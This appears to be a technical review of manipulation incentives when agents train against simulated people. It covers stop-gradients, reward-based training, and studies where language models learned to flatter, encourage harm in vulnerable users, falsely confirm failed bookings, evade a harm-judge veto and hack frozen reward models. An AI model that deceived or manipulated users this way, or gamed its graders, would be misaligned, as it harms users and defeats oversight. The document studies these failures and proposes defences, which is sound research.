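Machine learning researchers have studied the same gap between equilibrium and optimum in predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a higher interest rate because of it, and thereby makes default more likely. A model with parameters $\theta$ produces a distribution of outcomes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, just as a policy produces a reaction. For a loss $\ell$ on outcomes $Z$, there are two natural targets:

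$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A performatively stable model, $\theta_{\text{PS}}$, is the best response to the outcomes it brings about. A performatively optimal model, $\theta_{\text{PO}}$, has the lowest loss after allowing for its effect on those outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues analyse repeated gradient descent, which takes one gradient step on the current distribution, lets the distribution respond, and repeats. Stop-gradient training does the same with a predicted reaction in place of the distribution.

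One of their examples gives the same numbers as the toy reward. A coin lands heads with a probability that depends on a feature $X$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and on the prediction itself:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

The model predicts $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and its loss is the squared error. If predictions had no effect on the coin, the best $\theta$ would be $\mu$. The stable value is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal value is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, these three values are in the ratio 1 to 4/3 to 2, matching the three endpoints of the advice assistant.

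With $\mu = 0.2$, the example also shows what an optimiser gains by influencing the coin. When $X = 1$, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.767, and the coin lands heads 76.7% of the time. The optimal model predicts 0.9, but the coin lands heads only 80% of the time. Its probability is less accurate, yet its expected squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because it has made the coin more predictable. A stable model gets no credit for making the coin more predictable, but it still shifts the chance of heads from 70% to nearly 77%.

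Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl everywhere) and the model affects outcomes weakly enough. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. They also prove that under similar conditions all stable and optimal points lie close together. If the stable and optimal policies are close, a stop-gradient meant to prevent manipulation hasn't changed the policy much.

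Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable solutions can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for optimising the full objective instead. Most researchers in this literature treat missing the optimum as a drawback, but a designer who does not want the policy to exploit its effect on people uses the stop-gradient to avoid that optimum.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking whether a model is stable requires only the distribution that the model produces, whereas checking whether it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model on the distributions that those produce. A developer can therefore realistically verify that stop-gradient training has reached an equilibrium, but an equilibrium may still involve a good deal of influence. The stable, optimal and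 ordinary solutions are certain to coincide when the distribution does not respond to the model at all, which is the situation that reaction replacement creates.

### In reward-based training, the reward is already a constant

Everything so far assumes that training differentiates the reward. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO don't. To see why a stop-gradient has nothing to remove there, start from the expected reward over the actions that a policy might take in situation $s$:

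$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(a)$$

The policy's parameters $\theta$ determine how often it takes each action. Once the action is given, so is its reward, including the predicted reaction. The derivative therefore applies only to the probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_a r(a)\, \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta}$$

The derivative of a logarithm gives $\partial \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\, \partial \log \pi_\theta$. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average, which training can estimate from samples:

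$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(a)\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[ r\, \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\partial\theta} \right]$$

This is the REINFORCE update, also called the score-function gradient. In the graphs that Schulman and colleagues use to derive such estimators, sampling an action blocks differentiation, and every cost after it enters the formulas as a constant. Detaching $h$ therefore has no effect on the gradient, because $h$ is already a constant in this method.

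In the code examples in PyTorch's *Probability distributions*, the REINFORCE loss is the negative log-probability of the action multiplied by the reward, whereas the pathwise loss is the negative reward. The reward must be differentiable for the pathwise method, according to a comment in the code.

Suppose the advice assistant can give an honest answer, with a quality score of 1.0 and a predicted reaction of 0.2, or a flattering one, with a quality score of 0.7 and a predicted reaction of 0.9. The reward is the sum of the two scores. A single parameter $z$, the flattery logit, sets the probability of each answer. At $z = 0$ each answer has probability one half, and raising $z$ makes flattery more likely.

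| | Honest | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Predicted reaction | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Reward | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Derivative of the answer's log-probability in $z$ | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Probability × reward × derivative | −0.3 | +0.4 |

The gradient on $z$ is the sum of the last row, $+0.1$. The shortcut for two actions, which multiplies the product of their probabilities (0.25) by the difference in reward (0.4), gives the same answer. Detaching the reaction doesn't change the values 0.2 and 0.9, so the gradient is still $+0.1$. At a step size of 1, the probability of flattery rises from 50% to 90% in about 33 updates. If both answers instead receive the same baseline reaction, their rewards differ only because of quality, so the gradient is $0.25 \times (-0.3) = -0.075$ and training favours honesty.

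The word "baseline" has two unrelated meanings here. Policy-gradient methods often subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise, and Schulman and colleagues show that subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With a baseline of 1.4, the honest answer scores −0.2 and the flattering one +0.2, and the gradient on $z$ is still $+0.1$. A baseline reaction, by contrast, replaces the part of each answer's reward that comes from pleasing the person.

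GRPO can amplify a small difference in reward. In a group with one answer of each kind, the average reward is 1.4 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the normalised scores are −1 and +1. If the flattering answer's reward were only 0.01 higher than the other's, the normalised scores would be the same.

In the interaction example, the effect of a stop-gradient depends on the training method. With backpropagation, adding one moved the endpoint from $a = 2$ to $a = 4/3$. A reward-based method uses only the reward values, which are 0.5 at $a = 1$, about 0.78 at $a = 4/3$ and 1 at $a = 2$, so it moves toward $a = 2$ whether or not the code detaches $h$.

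Best-of-n selection needs no gradient. If honest and flattering answers are equally likely, a batch of four contains at least one flattering answer 15 times out of 16. The selector then always keeps a flattering answer, because it scores 1.6 and an honest one scores 1.2.

Reward-based code can still need a detach to compute the correct gradient. If the reward stays connected to the policy's parameters, for instance because the programmer sampled actions in a differentiable way, then differentiating the REINFORCE loss also produces a spurious term, the log-probability times the gradient of the reward. Detaching the reward removes that term and leaves the proper REINFORCE gradient, with all its pressure toward flattery. One can therefore infer little about manipulation from a `.detach()` next to the reward in such code.

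In some designs the gradient really does have two parts. Schulman and colleagues give the general formula for the case where the same parameters affect both the sampling of an action and its cost:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta} + f\, \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial\theta} \right]$$

This would apply if one network served as both the policy and the human model. Training could then change the modelled person's taste through the first term, which a stop-gradient would remove. The second term would still reward the policy for catering to that taste.

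### A second network can put the slope back

Some methods use derivatives but take them through a network that has learned from the reward's values, as DDPG does with its critic. If the code detaches $h$ while computing the reward, the critic still receives the full number as its training target. In the running example, the rewards at $a = 1$, 1.5 and 2 are 2, 2.75 and 3. A critic that fits these values with a quadratic curve learns

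$$Q(a) = -a^2 + 4a - 1$$

which peaks at $a = 2$. The actor recovers the slope through the reaction without any gradient passing through the human model.

A newer method has the same structure on a larger scale. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026) trains robots inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot will see after each action. Backpropagating through the large diffusion-based simulator would be impractical, so the policy's gradient runs only through a small model. The large model generates the experience, a matching reward model scores it, and the small model learns to imitate both. If a modelled human contributed to the large model's reward, detaching the human's output would not help, because the small model would learn from the scores how the human's reaction depends on the action.

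A system can therefore meet the description "no gradient flows through the human model" and still train its policy on a close approximation of that gradient. A reviewer should trace where the reward values are used, including which other networks train on them.

### What current systems use

Language assistants trained against simulated people learn mostly from rewards. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, extended GRPO to multi-turn conversations with a simulated user, and Phan and colleagues at Meta adopted that approach in October 2026. Phan and colleagues freeze their simulated user, leave its words out of the policy's loss, and pass no gradient through it. But each simulated reply still affects the rest of the conversation, and when a reply raises the task reward, GRPO reinforces the assistant's answers that led to that reply.

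Their method also has an extra training signal that uses a stop-gradient explicitly. After each answer, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, and writes a short note on how the assistant could have done better. A copy of the assistant then rescores the same answer with the note in view. For each token, let $\Delta$ be the log-probability with the note minus the log-probability without it. The token's weight in the update is

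$$g = \sigma\big(\beta\, \text{sg}(\Delta)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets the sensitivity. At $\beta = 1$, a token with $\Delta = 1$ gets a weight of 0.73, and one with $\Delta = -1$ gets 0.27. Training then raises each token's log-probability in proportion to its weight.

The weight plays the same role as the reward in REINFORCE. Differentiation treats it as a constant, but its value depends on how the simulated person reacted. This signal raised the average task score from 29.54 to 31.09 across nine simulated users that the assistant had not trained with. Information about a person's reaction can therefore improve a policy without any gradient passing through the person's model. The scores measure success at tasks, so they are not evidence of manipulation.

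Practice with world models is more mixed. Zeroth-order methods use only values, while first-order methods use derivatives. Amigo and colleagues say that two prominent diffusion-based systems, DreamerV4 and DIAMOND, typically rely on zeroth-order training. Their own first-order method learned a table-top pushing task from far fewer samples than PPO. Georgiev and colleagues, who also backpropagate through a pre-trained world model, report learning a policy in under ten minutes per task, with up to 27% higher reward than earlier methods across 80 tasks. If efficiency gains like these draw more developers to first-order training, stop-gradients will matter in more systems.

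A system's name may not be enough to tell whether it uses a zeroth-order or first-order method. Georgiev and colleagues class DreamerV3's policy training as zeroth-order, while Amigo and colleagues list the original DreamerV3 among first-order methods. Anyone judging a safety claim therefore has to look at the actual update.

First-order training over many steps also makes a stop-gradient harder to place. In the notation of Amigo and colleagues, $f$ predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the effect of the policy's parameters carries forward from step to step:

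$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\,\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{da_t}{d\theta}$$

If the state includes a modelled person's mood, a flattering message now can raise rewards several turns later. Detaching the mood only where it enters the reward still lets gradients flow through anything else the mood changes that earns reward, such as the person's willingness to keep talking. To block these gradients, the designer has to detach the mood in the state itself, at every step. Then the policy also gets no gradient for the ordinary benefits of keeping someone engaged, such as learning what they need.

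### Reward can reinforce what no gradient created

A similar argument came up in a debate about training on a model's internal activations. Developers can attach a probe, a small detector that reads these activations, and lower the reward when the probe finds signs of deception. The standard objection is that this also trains the model to deceive in ways the probe misses.

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees that such training is almost certainly a bad idea for today's language models. But he argues that a more brain-like design could avoid the most direct form of the problem. His design keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts of the system, with separate learning rules. The probe reads the beliefs, and the reward trains only the desires. Because the reward does not directly change the beliefs, no gradient pushes them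 to become harder for the probe to read.

In a footnote added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes conceded that this was oversimplified. Suppose there are two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. No gradient from predictive learning would produce or favor the second plan, but if it occurs by chance, reward will make it more frequent. A plan that only partly evades the probe might also earn some extra reward, and the system could improve on it step by step. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than training a language model directly against a probe, because the reward cannot freely rewrite the beliefs.

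A stop-gradient on a human model prevents training from using the model's gradient to find the words that would please the person most. But if the policy happens to produce those words and the reward counts the person's reaction, reward-based training still reinforces them.

How much protection this gives depends on how rare the behaviour is at the start. If one answer in a thousand is flattering, the gradient on the flattery logit in the two-action example is only about 0.0004, and a group of eight answers contains a flattering one less than 1% of the time. But over 100,000 answers, about 100 would be flattering even if training never made them more common, and reward could reinforce each one. The lack of a gradient may be a real obstacle to an elaborate manipulation that the policy would almost never produce by chance. But flattery is common in the human text that language models learn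 from, so an assistant is likely to produce some from the start of training.

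## What agents learn when trained against frozen simulated people

Experiments with language models show how much a policy can learn by trial and error about pleasing a simulated person. In the experiments described here, the simulated person or judge stays fixed while the policy trains, and training uses only the reward's value. No gradient passes through the fixed model, so detaching its output would not change the training.

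Such training can go wrong in the two ways described earlier. The policy may exploit errors in the simulated person, which mostly makes the assistant worse at its job. It may also find forms of influence, such as praise, that work on real people too, which makes the assistant manipulative after release.

Testing the trained policy on someone it did not train with helps tell these failures apart. A trick that depends on one simulator's error should stop working, while real influence should carry over. Testing on another simulator gives only partial evidence, because language models resemble each other and may share the error.

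### Manipulation learned from simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first clear demonstration that a language model can learn manipulation from simulated users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and placed it in four kinds of conversation:

- In a therapy-style chat, a user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
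- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question in a way that reveals their own opinion.

Another copy of the same model played the users and rated the assistant's messages, except in the conversations about a first harmful choice, where GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings because Llama's were not realistic enough. The training method was an iterated version of KTO, which learns from separate examples labelled good or bad. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users, the best-rated conversations were labelled good and the worst-rated bad, and training shifted the assistant toward the good examples.

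Before training, the assistant behaved well except in some conversations about a first harmful choice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The assistant encouraged drug use, violence and theft when the user wanted encouragement, and it agreed with political views however extreme they were. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices. When a booking failed, it claimed success, carried on as if nothing had happened, or asked whether the trip was a good idea.

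Under KTO, new behaviour arises only through random variation in the assistant's answers, so safety training had not made these behaviours too rare to appear during training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, and preliminary runs with a different training method gave similar results.

In the therapy chats, the researchers then made most users sensible and left only a few who rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these vulnerable users were 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

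The two-answer example from the discussion of stop-gradients shows why an assistant can learn to flatter even a small minority of users. Suppose every user gives the honest answer a reward of 1.2, but a vulnerable 2% give the flattering answer 1.6 and the rest give it 0.8. Flattering everyone earns 0.816 on average, flattering nobody earns 1.2, and flattering only the vulnerable users earns 1.208. A developer watching the average reward would not notice a gain of 0.008. But a method such as GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the flattering answer still gets the full positive score on a vulnerable user's prompt. The signal to flatter that user is as strong as the signal to be honest with any other user.

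The researchers built the vulnerability into the simulation by prompting the simulated users to respond well to harmful encouragement, and they concede that the setup for a first harmful choice was unrealistic. They ran no tests with real people. The experiment therefore shows that training will exploit a weakness in the ratings, but not how many people have that weakness. The false booking confirmation is the behavior most likely to work outside the simulation, since it needs only a user who cannot see the error message.

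### Why the mitigations failed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the manipulation. One was to mix ordinary safety data into every training round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

The other was to have GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before the assistant trained on them. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that turned vetoed conversations into thumbs-down examples. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

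In the booking task, the veto stopped the assistant from falsely telling users that bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising. In the therapy and political chats, the veto removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that passed.

Both mitigations leave the reaction path in place. Safety data adds a competing pressure, and the judge's veto removes some conversations, but the simulated user's rating still determines which of the remaining conversations the assistant is trained to imitate. The assistant therefore still receives the full reward for any influence the judge misses.

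Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without fixing the behaviour in the therapy chats. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

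### Changing the user now to earn more later

These conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. For influence that is rewarded later, they point to earlier work on recommender systems, including a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*.

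In that simulation, a recommender shows political content to users whose opinions shift in response, and it earns reward when they engage. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning. The recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because their engagement was then easier to predict.

They call this user tampering, and argue that remedies for reward tampering do not cover it. Current-RF optimisation, for example, removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function, but the polarising recommender leaves that function intact and alters the users whose clicks it measures. The clicks are real, and the function counts them correctly.

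The simulated users are designed to become polarised, so the agent's effect on them is meant to model real influence rather than an exploited error. The researchers chose the rules for how these users respond, and real users may respond differently.

### Persuasion that carried over to people

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a trained model on real people. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each wrote competing versions of a sales pitch for each product, an election message for each candidate and a social media post about each news story. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different people who voted for one version.

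One training method, rejection fine-tuning, uses best-of-n selection, training the model to imitate the version that won the vote. The other, text feedback, does the same but also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of each version.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as false product claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. The simulated audience voted between the trained model and the original, and the gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share of the votes exceeded 50%.

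| Model and task | Gain (points) | Problem checked | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
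| Llama, social media | 2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract pairs some headline figures from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, but the accompanying 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The relative increases also sound larger than they are. The 40% rise in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches amounts to about four more pitches out of 1,024.

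The clearest case is Qwen on the social media task, where its disinformation nearly tripled. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task, even though its posts became more popular.

Some of the harms also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with audience members defined only by traits such as age, sex and income, instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation still increased, by 19% and 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. A developer who tested only one audience could easily misjudge which harms to expect.

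Human participants compared product descriptions from the original Llama model and the one trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), while the simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time. At least in this task, the trained model had learned something that also influences real people, and the frozen simulator predicted the size of the effect well.

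But training raised the share of flagged pitches by only 0.3 percentage points, while preference for the model's descriptions rose by about 6 points. Most of that gain must therefore have come from something other than the extra false claims, such as clearer writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. The result shows that persuasion learned in simulation can transfer to people, but not that the deception persuaded them.

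Deception could plausibly transfer to real audiences, though. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information did not mention the material. A shopper reading the description is no more likely to spot this than the simulated customer was. Real audiences sometimes know more, and El and Zou suggest that training on feedback from such audiences might therefore reduce fabrication.

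They left reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO to future work. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) supports the broader finding with reinforcement learning. It finds that misaligned behaviour can emerge when a model is rewarded for persuasion, even if it is never instructed to misbehave, and that suitable safeguards can reduce the problem.

### Learning one simulator's habits

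A policy can exploit a simulated person even when the reward does not include that person's approval. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents to change database records, for example to book a trip or process a return. The reward depends on whether the database ends up in the right state. The simulated customer affects the reward only by supplying information and answering the agent's questions.

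They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a variant of GRPO against DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, and compared two settings of DeepSeek's temperature, which controls how random its wording is. The customer responds in nearly the same way each time at 0.1, and its replies vary much more at 1.0. The simulator's weights are frozen in both cases.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, the agent's performance in retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its performance with the original DeepSeek customer showed no such fall. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less reward in training, but its performance with GPT-4.1 stayed stable or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

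Zeng and colleagues conclude that the first agent learned to exploit the simulator's predictable phrasing, perhaps by asking questions in a way that produced extra hints. The evidence fits this explanation, although the curves alone do not show which tricks the agent used. Since the advantage disappeared with another simulator, the agent seems to have exploited an error in the first simulator rather than learned to influence people.

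*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found smaller differences in an exploratory experiment that trained agents with GRPO against either a 20-billion- or a 120-billion-parameter model playing the customer. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent outscored the other with the customer it had trained on, by 3.9 points with the smaller customer model and 8.8 points with the larger. The experiment used one training run per agent and 34 test tasks, and the comparison depended on when training stopped, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

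The obvious response is to vary the simulated person more. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), Phan and colleagues search for realistic ways for simulated users to behave while still pursuing their task, and report that training on the resulting conversations makes agents more robust. Variety makes it harder for an agent to rely on one simulator's quirks, but it doesn't protect against influence that works on most people, because that would also work on most realistic simulated people.

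### A fixed judge gives the policy time to find its mistakes

The human model may also score the agent's work without taking part in the conversation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained an AI counsellor using a model of clinical psychologists' preferences. The model was trained on their annotations to give higher scores to replies a psychologist would probably prefer. It stayed fixed while a variant of GRPO trained the counsellor for 200 steps.

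The predicted preference rose throughout training. On MindEval, a separate benchmark for mental health conversations, the counsellor's score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. About 60% of its replies eventually began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. The same thing happened in creative writing, with a reward model trained on people's preferences between stories. Nearly every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

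The counsellor's habit shows that training can go wrong even when every individual answer is judged correctly. A reply that begins with "Okay" is fine on its own, and psychologists may even have preferred some of these replies, but the opening becomes a problem when most replies use it. A model trained on preferences between individual replies can easily fail to penalise this repetition, and the policy will then keep earning a small bonus for the opening.

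The problem persisted in longer conversations. In a further experiment, another fixed language model played the patient, the counsellor wrote up to four replies, and the reward was the average of the preference model's scores. The preference model now had access to the counsellor's earlier replies, so it could detect repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell, while the reward kept increasing because the policy was exploiting the preference model rather than the simulated patient.

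Baldo and colleagues also retrained the preference model with about 15,000 new comparisons that targeted the bad habits they had found. Its accuracy on test data rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a new policy trained against it learned mostly different ways to exploit it. Accuracy on an ordinary test set therefore gives little idea of how well a fixed model will withstand optimisation.

Their own remedy keeps the preference model frozen but changes the rest of the reward during training. Every five steps, a separate language model checks recent answers for suspicious patterns and can add a penalty for one of them. With this method, the counsellor's score reached 3.92 and was still 3.80 at the end. The penalties only cover patterns that have already appeared and that the separate model flags as undesirable, so they are better suited to discouraging repeated phrases than influence that looks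 like good counselling.

### When a frozen judge is worse than none

*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that freezing a model can make exploitation easier. The experiment reverses the roles by training the simulated user against a fixed model. The simulated user is trained with GRPO to state its request fully while sounding natural, and the fixed model is a discriminator that judges whether a conversation's user messages came from a real person.

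The naturalness reward was 1 if the discriminator rated the messages as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise. Small changes in the discriminator's estimate usually left the reward the same, so the policy had no useful slope to follow. It still reached the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations. The discriminator rated these messages as more likely real, even though the policy's behavior did not resemble that of real users.

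To fix this, the researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on real conversations and the policy's recent and earlier ones. After training, they compared the results using several detectors. The pass rate below is the share of conversations that at least one detector judged more likely to be human. The last column gives the average probability of being real, according to a detector trained specifically to recognise that version of the simulated user.

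| Version of the simulated user | Pass rate | Average from its own detector |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 68.2% | 25.3% |
| Trained without a naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6% |
| Trained with a fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Trained with a regularly retrained discriminator | 71.8% | 9.4% |

The fixed discriminator made the simulated user less natural than having no naturalness reward at all. It rewarded the policy for every long message it wrongly scored as natural, and it never learned to detect these messages. Without that reward, the policy had no particular reason to adopt the strange style.

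Freezing therefore preserves a model's mistakes along with its accuracy. The policy can find a mistake by chance and then refine its answers to exploit it as fully as possible. If the simulated person's replies are nearly identical each time, as in the low-temperature *LOGIGEN* run, the policy has an even steadier target.

Retraining helps, but it did not make the simulated user indistinguishable from people. By the stricter measure in the last column, the version trained with the updated discriminator was easier to detect than the version before reinforcement learning. Gul and colleagues retrained during the run, whereas Baldo and colleagues retrained once and then froze the model again, which may explain why Baldo and colleagues' policy learned new ways to exploit it.

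Retraining also corrects only errors in the simulated person. Fresh data from real people would confirm that praise works, so the policy would keep using it and lose only the tricks that don't work on them.

### Frozen simulators can still be useful

Training against a frozen simulated person does not always end badly. Phan and colleagues built their simulator, MIMESIS, from human conversations, users' own accounts of what they were thinking, and 13 common behaviours such as changing requirements partway through. They then froze it and used it to train agents with GRPO in interactive tasks. The reward measured task success, as in *LOGIGEN*.

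They compared these agents with others trained against GPT-5.5 playing the user. Across nine simulated users that neither group had trained with, the agents trained against MIMESIS averaged 29.54 and those trained against GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10. The MIMESIS-trained agents scored higher with all nine, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. If they had mainly learned to exploit MIMESIS's errors, they would probably not have performed so consistently well with other simulated users.

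A more realistic simulator may help because ordinary language models are too accommodating when they play customers, so an agent trained with them has less need to learn how to handle difficult ones. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82% to 84% when leading commercial models played the customer. With simulators trained for the purpose, including MIMESIS, its success rate stayed within 10.3 points of the rate with real people.

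The comparison between MIMESIS and GPT-5.5 tests simulator quality, because both stayed fixed while the agents trained. It does not measure manipulation, and all nine new users were simulated.

Two studies did test usefulness with real people. Suh and colleagues found the 58% win rate mentioned earlier for an assistant trained against a simulator based on human messages. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, an assistant that had practised with simulated users helped 76 participants get closer to a reference image or text than the untrained version did, and they had to answer an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9. Both improvements are hard to explain as mere exploitation of a simulator.

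What agents learn seems to depend heavily on what the reward measures. MIMESIS agents had to complete a task, whereas the manipulative assistants studied by Williams and colleagues needed only a good rating. A task reward reduces the opportunities for manipulation but does not eliminate them.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares freezing, stop-gradient and reaction replacement under otherwise identical conditions. They all use reward-based training, so they don't test how well a stop-gradient works when training differentiates through the human model. They also don't measure how much manipulation would remain if the reward used a baseline reaction. The closest comparison is a recommender experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, which tests path-specific objectives against ordinary training.

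A direct comparison would need a setting that works with both kinds of training, such as image generation, and a final test with people. That test need not be large. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports a double-blind test in which 36 people held 239 conversations with two versions of an agent. A similar test could compare a policy trained on the reaction it causes with one trained on a baseline reaction. It would have to measure the quality of the work separately from how much people liked it, because otherwise a policy that flatters successfully would look like the better one.

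## Replacing the reaction in the reward

With a frozen or detached human model, an action that pleases the modelled person still earns a higher reward. Reaction replacement removes that advantage by scoring the action with a reaction it can't affect. This works whether training backpropagates through the reward or uses only its value, because pleasing the person no longer produces a gradient or raises the reward.

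The procedure has four steps:

1. List the human variables that the agent must not use as a means to reward, such as the person's mood, trust or opinions.
2. Choose a default action, such as a plain acknowledgement of the request, and predict the listed variables as if the agent had taken it.
3. Compute the rest of the reward from the candidate action, holding the listed variables at their predicted default values.
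4. Train on that reward.

For a single reply, the code changes from `r = R(s, a, H(s, a))` to `r = R(s, a, H(s, a_default))`. The human model can be the same network with the same weights.

In the running example, a default of $a = 0$ gives a baseline reaction of 0, so the reward is just $-(a-1)^2$. The rewards for the sampled actions 1, 1.5 and 2 change from 2, 2.75 and 3 to 0, −0.25 and −1. Best-of-n selection now keeps $a = 1$ instead of $a = 2$, and backpropagation gives a slope of zero at $a = 1$.

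In the two-action example, if the honest answer is the default, both answers receive the reaction predicted for the honest one, which is 0.2. The reward is then 1.2 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The gradient on the flattery logit changes from $+0.1$ to $-0.075$, and at a step size of 1 the probability of flattery falls from 50% to 10% in about 44 updates.

In both examples the baseline reaction only adds a constant, so deleting the reaction term would have worked just as well. Replacement is more useful when the action and the reaction interact, as in $r = -(a-1)^2 + 0.25\,a\,h$, where a pleased person takes up more advice. With a baseline reaction $h_0$, the best action is $1 + h_0/8$, which is 1 for a default of $a = 0$ and 1.25 for a default of $a = 1$. The second value is higher because offering more advice earns more reward when the person is already content,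 but the agent gets no reward for making them content.

### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this procedure to agents that act over many steps. They start from the path-specific effect, a quantity from causal inference. It measures what an action does along chosen paths in a causal diagram, while the variables off those paths behave as they would under a default action. Their path-specific objective scores a candidate action $a$ by

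$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon)$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $\bar a$ is the default action and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ stands for the values that the delicate variables would take under it. The policy $\pi$ supplies the agent's later actions, and $\epsilon$ covers all the chance influences on the outcome. The candidate and the default share the same $\epsilon$, so the calculation concerns one person on one occasion. The strict definition also subtracts the reward under the default action, which is the same for every candidate and doesn't change their order.

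From the decision onward, the replacement removes every arrow into the delicate variables from the agent's actions and from the ordinary variables. The arrows from the ordinary variables must be removed because the action could otherwise change the business plan, and the changed plan could lift the person's mood. No directed path then leads from the action to a delicate variable, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any of them. Ward and colleagues' theorem about intention implies that an agent that is optimal for this objective can't be influencing those variables intentionally either.

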